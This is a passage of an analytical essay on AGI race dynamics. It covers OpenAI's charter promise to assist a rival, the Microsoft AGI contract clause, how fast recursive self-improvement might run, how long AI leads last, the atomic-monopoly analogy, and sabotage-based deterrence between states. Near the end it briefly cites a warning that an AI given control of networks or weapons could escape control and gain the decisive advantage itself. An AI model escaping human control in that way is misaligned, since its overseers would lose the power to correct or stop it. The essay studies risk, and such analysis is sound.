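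Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's figure that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. This measures how much the AI agents work, so a day they waste counts as much as a day that leads to a discovery. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune, it could set its own research questions.

### A promise and a contract

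OpenAI's charter promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years," so the promise depends on recognizing in advance that the finish line is near.

OpenAI could make a race much safer by keeping this promise. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team model, the leader cuts safety only to stay ahead of its rival. If the rival withdrew, the leader could take full care, and the risk would be zero.

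But OpenAI would have to decide that its rival was ahead, that the rival deserved help and that the rival's odds of success within two years were better than even. The third judgement would be difficult even if the finish line were clear. Even odds over two years correspond to a constant hazard rate of about 0.35 a year. An executive who estimated the rate at 0.3 would calculate a 45 per cent chance and keep competing, while one who estimated 0.4 would calculate 55 per cent and stop. It would be hard to prove either of them wrong, and if the line were blurred, they might be estimating the chances of different events.

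It is unclear whether the promise still holds. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) neither repeated nor withdrew the promise, though he expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The promise was still in the charter in June, and Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, lists it among the commitments that survived.

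When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies". For years, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so it had a large financial interest in how AGI was defined. Willison (2026) observes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract like this needs something more concrete than the definition in OpenAI's charter. The Information reported in 2024 that, under an undisclosed agreement from the year before, the companies would treat AGI as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

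Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but the test was whether systems were able to generate it, and judging that requires a forecast. The test also had little to do with generality. A company could pass with one very profitable narrow product, or fail with a general system that it sold cheaply.

OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would declare this too early (Fortune, 2025). In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Under the agreement, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI therefore had a reason to want an early verdict and Microsoft a late one. An independent panel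 could remove that conflict of interest, but it would still have to decide whether a particular system met the definition.

Six months later the companies changed the terms again. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but no longer exclusively. Directions on Microsoft (2026) interprets the new payment terms as ending the "until AGI" condition. Willison thinks the whole AGI clause is no longer in force, and Tech Trenches quotes Brockman as telling reporters in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

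Two companies with billions of dollars at stake replaced AGI with dates and a payment cap, which an accountant can check. This is fairly strong evidence that AGI is a poor condition for a contract. It is not conclusive because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate, such as letting OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider.

### A line without a label

A race model needs a functional threshold, a level of capability at which the rivals' payoffs change, but it does not need an agreed definition of AGI. The full automation of AI research is an obvious candidate, and Gan measures progress between two milestones of roughly this kind.

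Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, but they accept that they could be wrong, that the effects might then be sudden, and that the world needs early warning. They add that a system could meet a definition of AGI while being far from recursive self-improvement, or be close to it without meeting the definition. Their argument is therefore much stronger against AGI as a label than against functional thresholds in general.

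A simple calculation shows why full automation might be a real threshold. Suppose that AI does part of the work of AI research 100 times as fast as people, and that people do the rest at their normal speed. If each task has to wait for the one before, research as a whole speeds up as follows:

| Share of the work that AI does | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
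| 100% | 100 times |

Automating the last tenth of the work makes research eleven times faster than it was at 90 per cent, so a lab that got there first might suddenly pull away from its rivals. However, Narayanan and Kapoor list several things that could hold research back even with very capable AI, including limited computing power and the need to collect real-world data. If these keep 5 per cent of the work at its old speed, research can never go more than 20 times faster, however good the AI becomes. The speed-up would then level off as automation spread, and no obvious point would mark the finish line.

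Even a sharp threshold could be hard to see from outside. The lab that crossed it would notice its own research speeding up, but its rivals would see only what it chose to release. The boundary between an assistant and a researcher also depends partly on how people manage the work. If an AI proposes 50 projects and a person approves five, OpenAI could reasonably claim either that a human was in charge or that the AI was setting its own research questions.

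Companies already use functional thresholds for danger. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, which Axios describes as being able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI didn't need a theory of intelligence to make this judgment. It slowed the release for more safety tests and limited the strongest capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI was judging its own model, but the declaration held back its own product, so it is more credible than a claim that would only have brought praise. Publicity probably made up for some of that setback, since a model too dangerous to release in full sounds impressive.

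### Racing toward a blurred line

How an unclear finish line affects a race depends on where the prize comes from. AI companies have promised AGI within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that a company seen as the leader may find it easier to attract customers, staff and investors. Those benefits go to whoever people believe finished first, whereas a decisive strategic advantage would go to whoever had the capability, even if nobody else had noticed.

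If the prize depends on what people believe, a small lead should matter less when it is unclear who has crossed the finish line. Astra led on ARC-AGI-3, but The Next Web reports that it was five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, before the firm rebuilt the index. When each company can point to a test it won, the contest is less decisive, and less decisive contests are usually safer in the models of Emery-Xu and colleagues and of Gan. An unclear finish line doesn't help if the winner's prize comes from the capability itself.

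Uncertainty about where the finish line is can also keep a laggard in the race. Suppose the leader is at 90 and the laggard is at 80 but moving 1.5 times as fast, so that they will draw level at 110. If the laggard knows the line is at 100, it knows it will lose and may as well quit. If it knows only that the line is equally likely to be at 100 or 120, it has an even chance of winning, so it stays in the race and the leader cannot slow down.

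Brockman implied that people would recognise the line only in hindsight. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes his prediction that in a couple of years people will look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time". If he is right, the leader crossed the finish line without slowing down, and the laggards kept competing.

Learning too late where the line is would especially hurt a plan to be careful near the end, where most of the danger falls in Gan's model. A lab that meant to slow down for the last three months, but learned where the line was three months late, would already have faced all of that danger. An agreement to pause at AGI would have the same weakness, so it would work better if it applied at an earlier point that outsiders could test for.

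Rivals also have to decide whether to believe a company that declares itself the winner. In the step race, a firm that is two steps behind quits, so a firm that is level with its rival would gain a lot by convincing the rival that it is two steps behind. The rival knows this, so it should ignore the claim unless an independent party can confirm it. If it believes the claim, it might speed up instead of quitting, as the United States did when the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile strength in the 1950s.

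Even published scores need checking. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed. The reported hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, and some of the changes favoured its competitors. An independent judge would have no reason to prefer one figure over another, but would still need to decide before the test which harness to use, whether cheating counts as failure and how often a system has to succeed.

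## Would the first to reach AGI stay ahead?

In a patent race, the winner keeps its prize because courts stop rivals from copying the invention. Nobody would give the first company or country to reach AGI a similar right, so a race to AGI is winner-take-all only if the winner can stay ahead by its own efforts. The argument that it could combines the idea of a decisive strategic advantage with the idea that AI would speed up AI research.

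### When a few months are enough

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares the leader's head start with the time AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the transition takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time. If it takes weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins, and it may then be strong enough to stop the others.

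The value of a head start depends on how fast capability grows. If a leader is four months ahead and both rivals improve at the same rate, the gap between them is as follows:

| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.26 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| Half a month | 256 times |

Suppose a developer's capability doubles every four months until it reaches AGI and every month after that. If the leader is twice as capable as its rival when it reaches AGI, the rival gets there four months later. By then the leader's capability has doubled four more times, so it is 16 times as capable as the rival.

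The ratio stays at 16 only while both developers keep doubling monthly. If each developer's burst lasts a year and it then returns to doubling every four months, the rival will keep doubling monthly for four months after the leader slows down, and the ratio will fall to 2. The leader would have a sixteenfold advantage for about eight months. To make that advantage permanent, the leader would have to use that time to stop its rival from catching up.

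It is hard to say how much advantage a factor of 16 would give. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that a very advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence without gaps, and so cancel the enemy's nuclear deterrent. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence were behind them. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country could be far behind in AI and still be very hard to dominate.

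### Can AI speed up its own improvement?

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, might speed up progress from doubling every four months to doubling every month. METR (2026) notes that some people use the term for any feedback of this kind, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself without human help.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask the narrower question of whether a developer's progress would speed up or slow down if it stopped adding researchers and computing power. They call the process a self-sustaining acceleration if progress would speed up.

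They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from more than 50 benchmarks. Improving the efficiency of training algorithms by 1 per cent adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is that each extra point has made AI research 9 per cent more productive since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 0.065 points would produce about 0.6 per cent more research. If 1 per cent more research improves the algorithms by 1 per cent, the original 1 per cent gain would lead to a further gain of about 0.6 per cent.

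Progress can speed up by itself only if each gain leads to another at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. By their estimate, the feedback loop is about 60 per cent as strong as it needs to be.

Even a loop that weak makes a lead more valuable. An initial gain of 1 leads to a further gain of 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5. If these strengths stayed constant and neither lab learned from the other, a lab with permanently twice its rival's outside resources would end up with algorithms between five and six times as efficient as its rival's. Without feedback, they would be twice as efficient.

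The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain because it depends on how much research it takes to improve the algorithms. Suppose research effort triples every year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient every year, as one estimate for the first stage of training suggests, 1 per cent more research brings 1 per cent better algorithms and the threshold is 15 per cent. Another estimate, covering the whole training process, is that algorithms become ten times as efficient every year. The threshold would then be about 7 per cent, and the present 9 per cent would already be enough.

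The 9 per cent is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues collect several reports of how much AI helps technical staff. Workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported roughly 4 times for one of its models. The lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's score on the index rose by about 19 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If research productivity doubled over that period, each point brought a gain of about 4 per cent. If it quadrupled, each point brought 7 or 8 per cent, and if it rose eightfold, between 11 and 12 per cent. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise almost fifteenfold. Even the eightfold figure, the highest of the three, falls short, and it is based on lines of code, which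 are easier to produce than discoveries.

But these are averages, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company released a preview of its coding agent. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates a more than 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he knows the work well but also has a stake in the forecast.

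Even full automation would not guarantee an acceleration. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because new ideas may get harder to find at a faster rate than the machines improve, or research may have to wait for computing power or data. But they do not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is strong enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

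*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* also describes an economic loop, in which higher output can pay for more research, which raises output again. This could help a leader whose models earn the most money. But a company has to sell its models to earn that money, and rivals can then study how the models behave.

### An acceleration that starts somewhere else

If progress does begin to feed on itself, that may not happen at AGI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the same loop as a series of development cycles. If one unit of extra capability could make research 30 per cent more productive, half of this gain survived testing and training to reach the next model, and the next unit were 10 per cent harder to achieve, the ratio of the remaining 15 per cent gain to the added difficulty would be 1.5. Any ratio above 1 means that gains grow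 from cycle to cycle.

In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress but doesn't change this ratio. A rich lab could therefore reach AGI first with a ratio below 1, while a slower lab that had automated its work better was already above 1. It would also be hard to notice when a lab's ratio passed 1, because acceleration looks like ordinary progress at first.

Burtsev's scenarios show how much the strength of the feedback matters to a leader. The dates come from values he chose for illustration and are not meant as forecasts.

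| Feedback in Burtsev's scenario | Time from AGI to superintelligence | Share of that time a four-month lead covers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 years | 0.5% |
| Weak, with a brief acceleration | 11.8 years | 3% |
| Strong but temporary | 2.7 years | 12% |
| Strongest | 5.4 months | 74% |

In the strongest case, a lab four months behind would reach AGI about six weeks before the leader reached superintelligence, and a lab six months behind would still be short of AGI at that point. In the other cases, many rivals would have time to reach AGI first.

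Labs also learn from each other, which can cause an acceleration that none of them could sustain alone. Suppose three identical labs are competing, and a gain of 1 at any lab leads, in the next cycle, to a further gain of 0.7 at the same lab and 0.2 at each of the other two. Each gain of 1 then produces a total gain of 1.1 in the next cycle, so progress speeds up. The lab that made the first gain starts 1 ahead of the others and is 1.5 ahead after the next cycle. Each later cycle adds half as much to its lead as the one before, so the lead never reaches 2. The group's gains keep growing, so the lead eventually becomes small by comparison.

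If each lab instead turned a gain of 1 into a further gain of 1.1 by itself and nothing leaked, the lead would grow by more in every cycle. So a decisive lead requires a lab to have a strong feedback loop of its own and to keep its discoveries from spreading.

### How long leads last now

Rivals in AI have usually caught up within months. Epoch AI counted how long each model stayed at the top of its index. GPT-4 led for 352 days from its release in March 2023. By June 2026, seventeen models had since taken the top place, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

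A company can stay in the lead longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and lost it 96 days later to o1, another OpenAI model, which led for 98 days, so OpenAI was ahead for more than six months. Some changes in first place were also not statistically significant, so the seven-week figure for how long leads lasted is somewhat too short.

The lag between closed models, which companies sell access to, and open models, which are published for anyone to run, is a better measure of how fast know-how spreads. Epoch AI found that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. The four-month estimate may be too low because an open model counts as having caught up if it is not significantly worse than the closed one. A stricter test gives six months.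 The average gap of eight points is also similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and the leading labs do not always release their best systems.

The gap between countries is wider. Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, a seven-month lead would be longer than the time from AGI to superintelligence, but in his other scenarios it would hardly matter.

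There has already been one test of what happens to laggards when progress speeds up. According to Epoch AI, the best score began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The methods soon spread, and open models stayed a few months behind. But with scores rising almost twice as fast, the same delay meant a capability gap of almost twice as many points.

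In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that know-how spreads because hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, and nobody can keep secrets on that scale. Researchers also move between labs. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she had co-founded, to lead OpenAI's work on recursive self-improvement. A lab that relied on a few researchers and many AI agents would have fewer people to lose. It could also keep its best model for its own use, so others might catch up more slowly than they have over the past three years.

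### Inventing AI and using it

A country could stay ahead in AI research without becoming more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who finds that the economic effect of a general-purpose technology depends much more on how well companies and governments use it than on who invented it. Suppose that one country's AI doubles productivity wherever people use it, while its rival's raises productivity by only 50 per cent. If the first country uses AI in a tenth of its economy and the second in three tenths, overall productivity rises by 10 per cent in the first and 15 per cent in the second.

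Narayanan and Kapoor think that building AGI first matters less than digitisation, cloud computing and training workers, and that the United States is well ahead of China in all three. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity and computers did. If so, reaching AGI four months late would put a country at very little disadvantage.

Their argument is strong for economic power but weaker for cyberattacks and AI research. A government trying to break into a rival's military networks would need a capable AI and a small team, but it wouldn't have to wait for hospitals and factories to adopt AI. AI research is unusually easy to transform because the company that builds a model is also its first user. In less than two years, Anthropic went from writing almost all of its code by hand to writing little of it that way.

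Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it control. To turn an eight-month lead into lasting dominance, the leader would have to give its AI control over networks, laboratories or weapons quickly, before knowing whether it could trust the AI. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the AI then escaped control, the AI, rather than the country that built it, would have the decisive advantage.

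### Four years with the only bomb

The atomic bomb is the best historical test of a decisive threshold. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, so for just over four years only one country had crossed an indisputable finish line.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not settle the rivalry with the Soviet Union. During the monopoly, Soviet-backed communists took control of governments across Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. One reason was that the United States had few bombs at first, only about 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. American leaders also chose not to start a war to prevent a Soviet bomb. They expected to have more time than they did. In July 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet test was mid-1953. Spies had helped Soviet scientists,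 whose first bomb closely followed an American design.

After 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union competed to build larger stockpiles. The United States had about 300 warheads in 1950 and more than 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet Union had around 40,000 in the 1980s. The hydrogen bomb was another finish line, which the United States reached in 1952 and the Soviet Union by 1955, but the build-up continued. When Richardson counted three great arms races in 1951, this was the only one that had not ended. A model that ended the race in 1945 with an American victory would have missed this later competition.

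The American atomic monopoly is good evidence that a discrete, visible and very destructive threshold need not be decisive. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an AI lead might compound, whereas the American lead did not, since an atomic bomb does not help anyone design the next one. On the other hand, Soviet engineers had to build reactors and processing plants before they could use what their spies had brought them, while a thief who copied an AI model could run it as soon as enough chips were available.

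### Stopping the leader before it arrives

Rivals who believe in a decisive threshold may act on that belief even if it is wrong. In February 1943, British-trained Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the Vemork plant, which made heavy water that Germany could use in nuclear research. The Allies feared a German bomb, but Germany was far from building one.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect something similar with AI. If a state appeared close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by striking data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat will discourage any state from trying. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

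A laggard would carry out the threat if it expected to lose less by attacking. Suppose that it would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive advantage, that sabotage works half the time, and that it would lose 20 to retaliation. If the laggard thinks that the line is decisive with probability p, sabotage reduces its expected loss from the rival's advantage by 50p, so it attacks when 50p is more than 20, or p is above 40 per cent. Because p is only the laggard's belief, a company that tells investors it is about to build AGI, and that AGI will bring dominance, could push p above 40 per cent even if neither claim were true.

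The laggard also has to act early, because sabotage may be useless after the leader has crossed the threshold. If it learns of the leader's progress three months late, it has to strike at least three months before the crossing, and it may attack a project that was never going to succeed. The leader can expect this, so it has reason to hide its work, which makes the laggard more suspicious, and to hurry, which leaves less time for safety.

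Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. The assumption that makes it worth winning, that the winner gains a decisive advantage, also makes it too dangerous to run, because rivals would have strong reason to stop it. When everybody in the example is certain that the line is decisive, the laggard attacks if it stands to lose more than 40. If it stands to lose less, the leader can race without being attacked, but an advantage that harms its rival so little is not decisive.

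This conclusion depends on how much the laggard would lose by attempting sabotage. If it would lose 60 from retaliation instead of 20, it would never attack, since an attack could save it no more than 50. Losses between nuclear powers could be far higher. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, and they doubt that cyberattacks alone would be enough. Governments may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack and less careful with their own systems.

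But they note that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a similar gamble would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. By Burtsev's reasoning, the early part of such an acceleration would be hard to see, so the clearest reason to attack might appear when little time was left, and governments would be under pressure to decide with poor information. Nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, so each side might believe it was strong enough to win a confrontation.

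Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American talk of a race that one side must win could help push China into racing. They advise the United States to put safety first, both on its own and in cooperation with others.

Clark's *The US's superintelligence strategy* summarises the advice of RAND, a research organisation, as spending money now to keep every option open, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will unfold. That is sensible if a country that falls behind can catch up, as rivals have so far. But if AI could go from AGI to superintelligence in less than half a year, a country might lose the chance to catch up before its government had decided to try.
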